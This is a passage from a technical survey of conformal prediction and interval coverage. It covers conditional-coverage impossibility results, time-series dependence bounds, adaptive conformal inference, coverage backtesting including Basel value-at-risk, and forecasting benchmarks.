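With n = 100 and ε = one in a million, for instance, the special pair appears in at most one sample in 10,000, so no method can reliably distinguish the two distributions. Because y was arbitrary, a 90% region at x must contain each real number with probability at least 90%. Its expected length within any range is at least 90% of that range's length, so its total expected length is infinite. Vovk shows that in classification the region must contain each label with probability at least 90%, so with ten labels it contains at least nine on average.

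The theorem applies to every P with continuous features, including the smoothest, so it rules out a method that gives short intervals when the data are smooth and long ones only when they are not. Under these conditions a forecaster can do no better than the useless rule described earlier, which ignores the data and returns either the whole line or the empty set.

The result depends on requiring the guarantee to hold for every distribution. If the forecaster assumes a linear model with normal errors of constant variance, the regression version of the t interval has exact coverage at every x and for every n large enough to fit the model. The result also depends on the features being continuous. When they take only a few values, calibrating separately within each group gives the full guarantee.

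A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* shows that this is almost as hopeless. One easy way to meet the requirement is to use a region with 99.5% marginal coverage. It misses at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be at most 5%. The paper proves that, for continuous features, no method that meets the requirement can have a shorter expected length than this approach, or simple randomized variants of it, could achieve if the distribution were known. For normal errors with constant variance, that makes the intervals at least 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals. A conformal region also needs about ten times as many calibration cases to be finite at the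 99.5% level as at the 95% level.

*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) relaxes the requirement differently. It treats the miss rate as a function of the features, averages it locally, and limits the overall size of the resulting function, mainly through its root mean square. The workshop's shared limit has miss rates of 0% and 20%, which average 10% but have a root mean square of 14.1%, so a 10% limit on the root mean square would exclude this region. The method achieves such a target at every sample size without assumptions about the distribution. The target still permits a high miss rate for a small enough share of cases.

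### A marginal floor with conditional coverage in the limit

Lei and Wasserman accept that feature-conditional coverage must be asymptotic and combine it with a marginal guarantee at every sample size. To show why the marginal guarantee alone is too weak, they take X and Y to be independent standard normal variables. Since X contains no information about Y, the sensible 90% interval for Y is ±1.645 for every x. But the smallest region in the plane that contains the pair (X, Y) with probability 90% is a disc of radius 2.146. Cutting the disc at the observed x gives an interval for Y with marginal coverage of exactly 90%. This interval covers Y with probability 96.8% at x = 0 but only 56% at x = 2. It is empty when |x| exceeds 2.146, which happens in 3.2% of cases.

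Their method divides the feature space into small bins and applies conformal prediction within each bin, with a score based on an estimate of the outcome's density there. At every n, coverage is at least 90% within each bin, so marginal coverage is also at least 90%. The bins shrink as n grows. If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the features and some other regularity conditions hold, the largest shortfall in coverage over all x tends to zero.

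If the smoothness assumption is wrong, coverage at individual values of x may be poor at any sample size, but the guarantee for each bin still holds. The asymptotic guarantee, as usual, does not specify how large a sample is needed.

### Approximate conditional or exact marginal coverage

Bootstrap researchers question whether an exact marginal guarantee is the right priority. A method with no guarantee might have 89% coverage for both pumps and motors. Its marginal coverage would be below 90%, but a customer with a motor would be much better off with it than with the workshop's shared limit.

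Wang and Politis (2021) argue in *Model-free Bootstrap and Conformal Prediction in Regression* that a forecaster usually has a particular new case and a particular data set in mind, and that when data are scarce, the coverage for these can be very different from the average over other data sets. They therefore see conformal prediction as better suited to large samples. Their alternative, the model-free bootstrap, estimates the distribution of the outcome given the features, uses this to convert the past outcomes into roughly independent uniform numbers, resamples those numbers and converts them back into outcomes. It then re-estimates the distribution from each artificial sample, which accounts for the estimation error that the plug-in method ignores.

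They compared the bootstrap with a conformal method based on the same estimates, in a simulation with one feature, a new case at x = 0.5 and a nominal level of 95%. With 50 observations and kernel estimates, which average over nearby cases, the two methods had almost the same average coverage, but many of the conformal intervals had coverage of 100%, and they were much longer on average. In larger samples, the conformal coverage at x = 0.5 settled near 92%, while the bootstrap coverage approached 95%. The conformal guarantee applies to the average over all x, so the 92% does not violate it, but the result supports the complaint that the guarantee gives no assurance to a forecaster interested in x = 0.5.

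The best reply comes from another simulation by Wang and Politis, with 50 features, a nominal level of 90% and estimates from quantile regression:

| n | Plug-in quantiles | Model-free bootstrap | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.7% | 75.8% | 100.0% |
| 250 | 65.9% | 79.1% | 100% |
| 500 | 77.8% | 80.6% | 98.4% |

The bootstrap improved on the plug-in method but still missed about twice as often as it should, even with 500 observations. The conformal intervals covered too often, and coverage of 100% suggests that they were too wide to be of much use. However, their coverage stayed above 90% when the underlying estimates were poor. With kernel estimates, all the methods had coverage between 87.6% and 92%, so the choice of estimator mattered more than the choice between bootstrap and conformal prediction. A forecaster who did not know the true distribution would have had to learn this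 from the data.

Wang and Politis also prove that the bootstrap has higher coverage than the plug-in method when n is above some threshold, which may depend on the problem. The simulation with 50 features did not confirm this, so they conclude that the threshold there must be well above 500. A claim of good approximate conditional coverage at n = 50 or 100 therefore rests on simulations from models that the forecaster hopes resemble the real problem.

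A forecaster can largely achieve both aims by building the conformal score from bootstrap estimates of how the outcomes vary with the features. The marginal coverage is then at least 90% even if the estimates are bad, and good estimates also bring the coverage close to 90% at most values of the features.

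## Forecasting a time series, where the data are not exchangeable

The rank argument fails when a score's position in time affects its size. Suppose the workshop's repairs take longer every month while its formula stays the same, so each error is larger than the one before. The newest error is then always the largest, and a finite conformal region misses the outcome however many past errors the workshop has ranked. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* describes a sudden version of this problem, in which a forecaster calibrates on a website's daily visitors from January to November and a viral video triples the traffic on 1 December.

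Dependence causes problems even when every observation has the same distribution. In the earlier weather example, each day repeats the last with probability 0.9. Suppose a forecaster's absolute errors are spread evenly between 0 and 5 on wet days and between 0 and 4 on dry days. An interval of plus or minus 4 covers the outcome on 90% of all days, but on only 82% of days that follow a wet one. Similar scores also cluster in time, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 independent scores.

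A forecaster that uses recent values can make the errors dependent even when the data are independent. For example, if the forecast for tomorrow is today's value, a single outlier produces two large errors in a row. Neighbouring errors are therefore related in a way that distant ones are not, so the scores are not exchangeable even though the data are.

The argument about classes of distributions showed that no useful guarantee can cover every possible series. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves a related result for a stream of forecasts. No method with bounded regions can guarantee that, with high probability, every region has at most an α chance of missing the outcome given the past. The forecaster issues each region before seeing the outcome, and a shift at that moment can move the outcome far outside it. A forecaster must therefore either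 assume limits on dependence and drift or accept a guarantee about an average over time.

### How much coverage dependence can cost

*Predictive inference for time series*, by Barber and Pananjady, takes the first course and examines why split conformal prediction often works well on series that are far from exchangeable. In the paper's first experiment, each outcome is a known function of the features plus an error, and each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent normal shocks. Errors up to t steps apart share shocks, and errors further apart are independent. The forecaster knows the function, so any loss of coverage comes from the calibration. Averaged over a million simulated series per setting, coverage was the nominal 90% for t = 0 and lower otherwise, and the loss looked proportional to t/n.

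To explain this pattern, they define a switch coefficient, which measures how much the distribution of the scores changes when an early stretch and a late stretch are swapped. With ten scores and a gap of τ = 5, for example, one comparison is between scores 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 and scores 9, 10, 1, 2, 3, where each list is a stretch of two followed by a stretch of three. The coefficient is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two lists. It is zero if the scores are exchangeable, or if the series is stationary (its distribution does not change over time) and scores on either side of the gap are independent.

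The proof repairs the rank argument in three steps:

1. Deleting τ scores changes the rank of the newest score by at most τ, which costs at most τ/(n + 1) in coverage.
2. If the switch coefficient is small, the newest score in the shortened list ranks much as an earlier score does in the switched list.
3. Averaged over all the places where the series can be cut, each score takes one turn in last position, so its rank is again close to uniform.

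For a fixed forecaster that uses no past values, this gives, for every n and every gap τ,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [τ/(n + 1) + average switch coefficient at gap τ].

Suppose the errors are stationary, errors more than 5 steps apart are independent, and there are 200 calibration points. With τ = 5 the coefficient is zero, so coverage falls short by at most 5/201, or about 2.5 percentage points, and a nominal 90% region has coverage of at least 87.5%.

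A forecaster who knows that the dependence lasts 5 steps can remove the shortfall by using the 186th smallest score instead of the 181st, which gives coverage of at least (186 − 5)/201, or 90.05%. The forecaster can also keep only every sixth error, counting back from the new one. The 33 errors that remain are independent of one another and of the new one, so the ordinary rank argument applies and the 31st smallest gives coverage of at least 31/34, or 91.2%.

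If no scores are tied, the same loss term limits how far coverage can exceed the nominal level. Barber and Pananjady show that the bound is close to the best possible when expressed through the β-mixing coefficient. For a past and future separated by a gap of τ steps, this coefficient, β(τ), is the largest difference between their joint probabilities and the probabilities they would have if independent. For stationary series, the loss of coverage is at most τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ). If the observations can take infinitely many values, then for any b between 0 and 1 and any n for which 0.9(n + 1) is a whole number, there is a stationary series for which the best choice of τ makes this bound at most b, yet a 90% region loses at least 0.225b of coverage. So no general bound of this form can be smaller by more than a factor of about 4.4.

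Coverage can fall slightly more when the forecaster has memory. If the forecast uses the last L observations, the loss of coverage for independent data is at most L/(n − L + 1), which is half a percentage point for L = 1 and n = 200. Coverage can fall further if the forecaster is fitted on the data just before the calibration data, because the first few calibration scores then depend on the data used for fitting. In the example with 5-step dependence, this raises the bound on the loss from 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

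### When the length of the dependence is unknown

Unlike a limit theorem, the bound holds at each n, but the forecaster needs a number from outside the data to evaluate it. In the weather example, that number is the 0.9. If the errors depend on one another only through whether each day is wet or dry, then 2β(τ) = 0.8^(τ+1). At n = 200, the best choice is τ = 16, and the loss is at most 10.2 points. At n = 2,000, the loss is at most 1.5 points.

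Dependence on the past can also fade so slowly that the observed data don't reveal the problem. Suppose the absolute error starts at a random point between 0 and 1, rises by 0.0001 per step and drops back to 0 on reaching 1. At each step it also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of jumping to a new random value. This series is stationary and β(τ) falls to zero, so the coverage of a 90% conformal region tends to 90% as the number of calibration errors, n, grows. But with 199 calibration errors, the next error is almost always larger than all of them, and coverage is about 2%. At any given n, slower rises and rarer jumps can bring coverage arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantee for the class of all β-mixing series is therefore a pointwise limit, like the retailer's.

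*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier, weaker bound, also for stationary β-mixing series, which include many standard models of changing means and changing volatility. Its proof bounds the distance between the observed distribution of calibration scores and the true one, which gives a coverage loss of order √(τ/n), ignoring logarithms, instead of τ/n. Halving this bound takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Even for independent data, the paper's general formula allows a loss of about 12.5 percentage points at n = 200, where the actual loss of its uncorrected percentile is under half a point. Dependence had only a small effect in the paper's experiments, so the size of the bound reflects the proof more than the method. The approach also limits the shortfall in realized coverage over a whole run of test cases,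 which a bound for one forecast does not.

Some simple series are not mixing at all. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give the example

Yₜ = (Yₜ₋₁ + coin toss)/2,

where the toss is 0 or 1. Each value is the fractional part of twice the next one, so a single late value determines the entire past, and no gap makes past and future nearly independent. Yet a toss soon loses its influence, since each step halves it. Zhai and colleagues measure dependence by replacing one random input and recording how much this changes the later scores. If Θ is the total of these changes, the coverage error at large enough n is at most

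2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3).

The estimates for the coin-toss series imply that Θ is at most about 4.4, so the bound falls to one percentage point at about 130 million observations. Although the theorem holds in finite samples and specifies every constant, no forecaster could use it for this series. The error is of order 1/√n under an extra condition on the density of the scores, but the coin-toss series does not meet that condition.

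Zhai and colleagues also treat long memory, where correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. When forecast errors are weighted sums of past normal shocks, the bound on the coverage error depends on how fast the weights shrink. If the weight of a shock after j steps is proportional to j^(−0.9), the coverage error is at most of order n^(−1/2). If the weight is proportional to j^(−0.6), the error is at most of order n^(−0.2), so halving the bound requires 32 times as much data.

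These results are about split conformal prediction, and other ways of reusing data can be more fragile. The jackknife fits the model without each past case in turn and uses the errors on the omitted cases to set the width of the prediction region. In *Leave a Window Out*, Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) tested it on 200 points from a series in which each value is the sum of two successive shocks, with a forecaster that averages what followed the two most similar past values. The jackknife undercovered severely, especially when each observation had many dimensions, while split conformal prediction stayed near 90%. When the jackknife omits a case from the middle of the series, the training data still include the next case, which shares a shock with the omitted outcome and would not be available in a real forecast. In high dimensions the squared errors on omitted cases are only about half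 as large as those of real forecasts. Jiang and colleagues propose to also leave out a window of cases that follow the omitted one.

### Drift and rolling calibration

If the distribution of the errors changes over time, old errors can be unrepresentative of current ones, so many forecasters calibrate only on the m most recent. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, derives how to choose m for a series of length T. In the basic case, the distribution changes by at most a constant times k/T over k steps. A window of m errors has a bias of order m/T from drift and sampling noise of order 1/√m. These balance when m is of order T^(2/3), which gives a coverage error of order T^(−1/3). Halkiewicz proves that no method has a better rate for this class of series.

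For T = 1,000, this suggests a window of about 100 errors and a coverage error of about ten percentage points, each multiplied by a constant that the forecaster cannot observe. Halkiewicz therefore recommends choosing the window length m by its performance on held-out errors. On six real series and 93 from the M4 forecasting competition, rolling calibration scored better than calibration on the full history in 86% of comparisons, using a score that penalises both width and misses.

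The assumption also means that as T grows, the same total drift is spread over more steps, as if a fixed period were measured more finely. But a company that waits another ten years gets ten more years of drift. If the distribution changes by a fixed amount δ per step, the best window has about δ^(−2/3) forecast errors, and the coverage error stays near δ^(1/3) however long the history is.

Giving older errors less weight is a smoother version of the same idea. In the simulations of *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), standard split conformal prediction lost substantial coverage under drift and sudden changes, while weighted versions stayed closer to the target. But weights that decay too quickly can make the region unbounded, because the unknown new score always has a weight of one. If each past score has 0.9 times the weight of the next, the past weights sum to less than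 nine. The new score then has more than a tenth of the total weight, so the 90% region is the whole line at every sample size.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A forecaster can avoid assumptions about drift altogether by correcting the width after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by adjusting the level at which they ask for each region. Let α be the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and αₜ the working level at time t. The method repeats four steps:

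1. Rank the recent scores and issue the conformal region with miss rate αₜ. If αₜ is below 0, issue the whole line, and if it is above 1, issue the empty set.
2. Observe the outcome and set errₜ = 1 if the region missed it, or 0 if not.
3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ > 0 is a fixed step size.
4. Update the forecaster and its scores if desired, and continue with αₜ₊₁.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which widens the next region. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

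The guarantee follows from bookkeeping and needs no probability. Once the level falls below 0, the region is the whole line, which cannot miss, so the level must rise. Likewise, above 1 the empty set must miss and the level must fall. Since a single step moves it by less than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates gives

αₜ₊₁ at time T = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses in T forecasts),

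and so, for every sequence of outcomes and every T,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

For α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 the bound is about 0.36 at T = 500 and 0.018 at T = 10,000. The first figure would allow a miss rate of 46%, but most of it comes from the possibility of too few misses. The level cannot fall below −γ, which limits the excess of misses over αT to (α₁ + γ)/γ. Fang uses this one-sided version, and it is much tighter:

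| Forecasts T | Two-sided bound on the gap | Highest possible average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.362 | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 12.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 10.2% |

In this example, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most 21, over any number of forecasts. A larger γ lowers this limit but makes the regions less stable. When the website's traffic triples, the method with γ = 0.005 might miss 23 days in a row before its region becomes the whole real line. With γ = 0.05 it would miss at most three, but in calm periods every miss would widen the next region sharply.

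Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method with γ = 0.005 on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. They calibrated on the previous 1,250 trading days and tracked coverage over windows of 500 days. They printed results for four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90% on all 12. This depended partly on the score, which was the error divided by the predicted volatility. With the plain error as the score, coverage swung much more widely around 90%, even though the long-run guarantee was the same.

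### A long-run average does not guarantee the next forecast

A rule that issues the whole real line nine times, then the empty set once, and repeats this cycle has realized coverage of exactly 90% after every tenth forecast, whatever the data. Yet every tenth region is certain to miss. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a rule as a baseline to show that coverage alone is a poor measure. The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference permits this behaviour because it depends only on the number of misses, regardless of when they occur. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) makes the same objection to long-run coverage as a standard of validity.

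A tight guarantee on average coverage can even make individual forecasts worse. Suppose the data are independent and a forecaster knows the true 90% region. The number of misses in T forecasts then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3√T, or 300 in a million forecasts. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 never has more than 21 misses beyond the expected 10%. To achieve this, it must issue regions that are too wide after a run of chance misses, and it also issues regions that are too narrow after a run of hits, although the distribution of the data has not changed.

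Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, find where this conflict begins. They require realized coverage to approach 90% at a given rate on every sequence, then count how often, on independent data, a method's hits and misses must differ from those of an ideal forecaster with exactly 90% coverage at each step. If the allowed gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can meet the requirement and differ only about √T times, the same order as split conformal prediction. Faster rates force more disagreements, which at the 1/T rate of adaptive conformal inference make up a fixed share of all forecasts in the worst case. Shrinking the step size over time reduces the oscillation but loosens the long-run guarantee.

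The fraction of misses that occurred can also differ from the average probability of a miss. A region with a 50% chance of missing may contain the outcome by luck, in which case realized coverage does not reveal the risk. Fang bounds the average miss probability by adding to the count of misses a margin for luck and a reserve for the time the method needs to adapt. With high probability, the average miss probability since the start then stays at or below α at every time, whatever shifts occur. The reserve makes the initial level negative, so the method's first prediction region is the whole real line.

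Gibbs and Candès can bound the coverage at a particular time step only by assuming a model in which the distribution shifts gradually. In that model, the coverage at a single step is close to the target on average if the shifts are small, but the bound depends on the size of the shifts, which the forecaster does not know.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

A retailer planning a year's stock needs a forecast for each of the next 12 months. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2024) shows that, in a broad class of autoregressive models, even the best h-step forecasts have errors that are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. In a random walk, for example, each value is the last one plus an independent shock. The 12-month error is therefore the sum of the next 12 shocks, and the errors of forecasts made in January and February share 11 of them.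 The 12-month error also has 12 times the variance of a one-month error, which is why Wang and Hyndman calibrate each horizon separately.

Dependence between the errors and the delay in observing them both weaken the coverage guarantee. When the retailer makes a 12-month forecast, the errors of the last 11 such forecasts are still unknown. With 200 known errors, and allowing for the missing ones, Barber and Pananjady's theorem bounds the loss of coverage at about 10 percentage points. Keeping only errors 12 months apart leaves 17 independent ones and restores the exact guarantee for the random walk, but the 90% region must then use the largest of them.

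Wang and Hyndman extend adaptive conformal inference to h-step forecasts by updating the level with the most recent h-step outcome. The level can keep falling after it drops below 0, because outcomes for earlier, narrower regions are still arriving. By the same calculation as before, the excess of misses can reach about α₁/γ + h, or 32 instead of 21 for h = 12. Wang and Hyndman also observe that longer horizons generally lead to larger deviations from the target in limited samples.

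Twelve separate 90% intervals do not contain the whole year's path with probability 90%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α among the horizons, so each interval must have a level of 99.2%. Even with exchangeable errors, a finite interval at that level requires at least 119 calibration cases per horizon.

### Panels of exchangeable series

The exact guarantee holds again when the forecaster has many series that are exchangeable with one another. Suppose a hospital uses a fitted model to forecast patients' temperatures over the first 12 hours after admission. For each of 99 past patients not used to fit the model, it records the largest absolute error over the 12 hours. If a new patient is exchangeable with these 99, a band around the forecast whose half-width is the 90th smallest of these errors contains the new patient's entire path with probability at least 90%. Nine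 past patients are enough for a finite band at this level. Readings within a patient can depend on each other in any way, because each patient contributes only one error to the ranking.

The probability is an average over patients. If the hospital instead calibrates each hour separately, 90% coverage at every hour could mean that one patient in ten is outside the intervals all day while the other nine are always inside them. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022), which studies panels of this kind, builds on Lei and Wasserman's impossibility theorem for continuous features. Here the features are a patient's own earlier readings, so the hospital cannot promise 90% coverage for patients with any one exact history.

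Exchangeability also depends on when the outcomes become known. The hospital has seen the full 12 hours of every past patient before the new one arrives. A chain that forecasts next week's sales in 99 similar shops has not yet seen those sales in any of them, so it has to calibrate on earlier weeks. A holiday or a recession would affect all the shops at once.

When the series in a panel are not exchangeable, the guarantee is again about a long-run average. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates the level as outcomes arrive, when the forecaster sees only some of them. The update determines the average miss rate on the outcomes the forecaster sees. Extending the guarantee to the unseen outcomes requires an assumption that links them to the seen ones. A second assumption ensures that the widest region the method can issue is wide enough.

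## Testing stated coverage against a record of forecasts

Once the outcomes are known, a forecaster can compare the nominal level with the realized coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fell inside their regions. Zhai and colleagues ask how to tell whether a gap between the two is due to faulty regions or to chance. For example, nominal 90% intervals for electricity demand might contain only 85% of the outcomes.

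The answer depends on the size of the record and on how many cases set the width. Suppose a forecaster calibrates a split conformal region once on n cases and uses it for the next m. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the realized coverage is approximately

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m)).

With n = 1,000 and m = 100, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so a shortfall of five points is 1.6 standard errors and could easily arise by chance. With m = 500, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the same shortfall is 3.0 standard errors and is unlikely to arise by chance.

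A long record measures the coverage of the one region in use, not the method's marginal coverage. The standard error therefore stays above √(α(1 − α)/n), or 0.95 points here, no matter how long the record is.

Asymptotic validity guarantees nothing at n = 1,000, so no record collected at that sample size can contradict it. Finite-sample validity does guarantee coverage at that size, so a record can count against it. For split conformal prediction, however, the guarantee is a theorem, so if coverage falls short by more than chance can explain, either the cases were not exchangeable or the forecaster miscalculated. A good record cannot confirm either guarantee, because it comes from only one source of data.

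### The exact law for exchangeable cases

The standard error is useful only when n and m are large enough for a normal approximation. *On the universal distribution of the coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact probability of every possible number of hits when the scores are exchangeable and have no ties.

The workshop's 19 calibration errors divide the line into 20 gaps, and the next error is equally likely to fall into any of them, by an extension of the argument about ranks. Eighteen gaps lie below the limit of 4.3 hours, so the region covers the next repair with probability 18/20. If it covers that repair, the new error splits one of those 18 gaps in two, and the region covers the second repair with probability 19/21. If it misses, that probability is 18/21. A hit makes later hits more likely because it is evidence that the limit is high.

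Continuing in this way gives

Pr(j of m covered) = (m choose j) × [b(b + 1)…(b + j − 1)] × [g(g + 1)…(g + m − j − 1)] / [(n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + m)],

where b = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, g = n + 1 − b, and an empty product equals 1. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial distribution. For the workshop's next ten repairs, b = 18 and g = 2:

| Repairs covered out of ten | Exact probability | With an independent 90% chance for each |
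|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| 9 | 31.2% | 38.7% |
| 8 | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 6 or fewer | 3.6% | 1.3% |

Both columns average nine, but very poor records are almost three times as likely under the exact law. In the earlier example with n = 1,000, the exact chance of 85 or fewer hits in 100 is about 8%, and of 425 or fewer in 500 about 0.3%. The normal approximation gives 5.6% and 0.1%. Ties can only add hits, so they do not make a low count more likely.

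As m grows, the realized coverage follows the Beta law for a single calibration sample, so it can be far from the nominal level when n is small. Marques F. simulated 10,000 runs, each with ten calibration cases, a nominal level of 80% and 1,000 forecasts. A random term shared by all the cases in a run made them exchangeable but not independent. In one run the realized coverage was 22.9%. The method was still valid, and the exact law gives about a one in seven chance that at least one of 10,000 runs will have coverage that low.

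### When misses cluster

In a time series, one miss often makes another more likely, which increases the standard error. The indicator Iₜ is 1 if the region covers the outcome at time t and 0 if not. Zhai and colleagues replace α(1 − α) in the standard error formula with the sum of the covariances between I₀ and Iₕ over all lags h, positive and negative.

In the earlier weather example, an interval of plus or minus 4 covers 80% of wet days and all dry days, and each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.9. The covariance at lag h is then 0.01 × 0.8ʰ, and the sum is 0.17 instead of 0.09. With n = 1,000 and m = 500, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points, so a five-point shortfall is 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.0.

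A forecaster does not know these covariances, so Zhai and colleagues estimate their sum. They divide the calibration data into blocks of consecutive cases, compute the share of cases covered in each block, and multiply the variance of these shares by the block length. For blocks of 100 days, the shares would have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points if hits were independent and about 4.1 points in the weather example. The blocks must be long enough to capture the clustering, but longer blocks leave fewer shares for estimating the variance.

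This test of a coverage guarantee is only asymptotically valid. Zhai and colleagues simulated two models in which volatility changes over time, using nominal 90% regions and a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With 512 calibration cases and 512 forecasts, the false alarm rates were 10.5% and 12.9%. They fell to 5.5% and 5.6% with 524,288 of each. Critical values from a t distribution reduced the rates at 512 cases to 4.8% and 6.2% by allowing for the small number of blocks. With ten blocks, this correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.38, so the shortfall of 2.2 standard errors in the weather example would no longer be significant.

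Ignoring the dependence is much worse. The formula for independent scores gave false alarm rates of 16.0% and 32.1% at the largest sample size, and more data would not help.

Long memory can make even a very large record of forecasts uninformative about coverage. Zhai and colleagues simulated a series in which the effect of a shock after j steps fades as j^(−0.6), using more than a million calibration cases and as many forecasts in each run. Across runs, the middle 95% of realized coverage rates still ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%. For such a series, realized coverage of 85% over a million forecasts would therefore be no evidence against the nominal 90%.

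For series whose observations are dependent over time, the block method repeats both calibration and evaluation on many short stretches of the calibration data, then rescales the results to the full length. One test used hourly electricity demand in New England, with 8,760 hours for calibration and the next 8,760 for evaluation. The realized coverage was 91.2%. If the hours were independent, 95% of such records would have coverage between 89.1% and 90.9%, so 91.2% would be significant overcoverage. The block method gives a wider range, 84.4% to 93.5%, which includes the realized coverage.

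The wider range is more believable, but it includes 85%, so intervals that missed 15% of the outcomes over a year of hourly forecasts would also pass this test. The range depends on a limit theorem for normally distributed series, which Zhai and colleagues use here as a working approximation.

### Rare misses in bank risk models

A bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is a one-sided prediction limit, the loss that its model predicts the bank will exceed on only 1% of trading days. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, an international standard for banks that use their own models to set capital requirements, supervisors check the limit by counting exceptions, the days with a loss above it, over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone. Five to nine put it in an amber zone, where a multiplier in the capital requirement rises from 1.50 to between 1.70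 and 1.92. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may forbid the model.

An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, and a model with 98% coverage, which misses twice as often, should have five. Chance easily blurs such small counts. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for each possible cut-off, assuming independent days:

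| Reject the model at | Accurate 99% model rejected | 98% model accepted | 97% model accepted | 95% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No cut-off makes it rare both to reject an accurate model and to accept an inaccurate one, which is the Basel Committee's stated reason for not relying on a single threshold. By a normal approximation, distinguishing a 1% miss rate from a 2% one with a 5% risk of error each way takes about 1,550 independent days, or six years of trading, while distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 130 days. For individual trading desks, the standard allows up to 12 exceptions a year at the 99% level. A desk whose limit actually has 95% coverage would pass that part of the test 51.8% of the time.

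These error rates also apply only if the model's coverage is fixed, but a bank has to estimate its limit from past losses. Suppose it uses the second-largest loss of the past 250 days as the limit for the next 250. If the days are exchangeable, the average coverage is 249/251, or 99.2%, so the method is valid at the 99% level. The exact distribution of the number of exceptions gives a 10.8% chance of five or more, the same as in the table, but a 0.5% chance of ten or more. A valid method would therefore fall in the red zone nearly twenty times as often as the table implies. Real losses cluster in turbulent periods, which makes extreme counts even more likely.

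### Measured coverage in competitions and benchmarks

Forecasting competitions have provided much larger records. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined 1,001 series from the first of a long-running set of competitions. For most series, horizons and methods, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share during model fitting but much higher for actual forecasts.

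The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series and 61 methods, and its organisers added prediction intervals to the evaluation (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M4 Competition*). They judged the intervals by a scoring rule and also published the absolute difference between each method's coverage and the 95% target, according to their website (MOFC, *M4 competition*). A later analysis by Grushka-Cockayne and Jose found that intervals across the submissions were too narrow, according to Manokhin (2026, *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools*).

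Many benchmarks from 2026 test time-series foundation models, large neural networks trained on many series to forecast new ones without refitting. *Pythia* (2026) reports the clearest shortfall. It evaluates nominal 80% intervals from two versions of one model on 1.19 million values in 12,729 forecast windows. Coverage was about 75% for one version and 72% for the other. If the windows were independent, chance could not explain the gap, because the standard error would be only 0.35 points even if the intervals in each window all covered their values or all missed them.

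Good results on public benchmarks also need caution, because a foundation model may have trained on the series it forecasts. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites a finding by Meyer and colleagues that only about 6% of 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 such models had never appeared in any model's training data. It also cites Adler and colleagues, who found that the calibration error of five foundation models on six public data sets grows with the length of the forecast.

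Coverage can differ widely from one data set to another, and an average over data sets hides this. In *RareCP* (2026), which tests nominal 80% intervals, one forecaster had 92% coverage on hourly solar data but only 52% on hourly M4 series. Coverage on those M4 series ranged from 24% to 90% across eight forecasters.

An average over time can also hide seasons of poor coverage. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tracked the nominal 80% intervals of three foundation models on daily bike rentals. Coverage fell below 60% over some runs of 100 consecutive forecasts. Errors were largest in summer, so the intervals were least reliable when demand peaks and a rental company most needs them. Adaptive conformal inference did not necessarily fix this. For one model on one of their data sets, at horizons of one to four steps, coverage over short windows typically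 differed from the nominal level by 7.9 points with the model's own intervals and by 10.0 with adaptive conformal inference. Their own method, which forecasts the size of the next error from recent ones, reduced the difference to 5.1 points.

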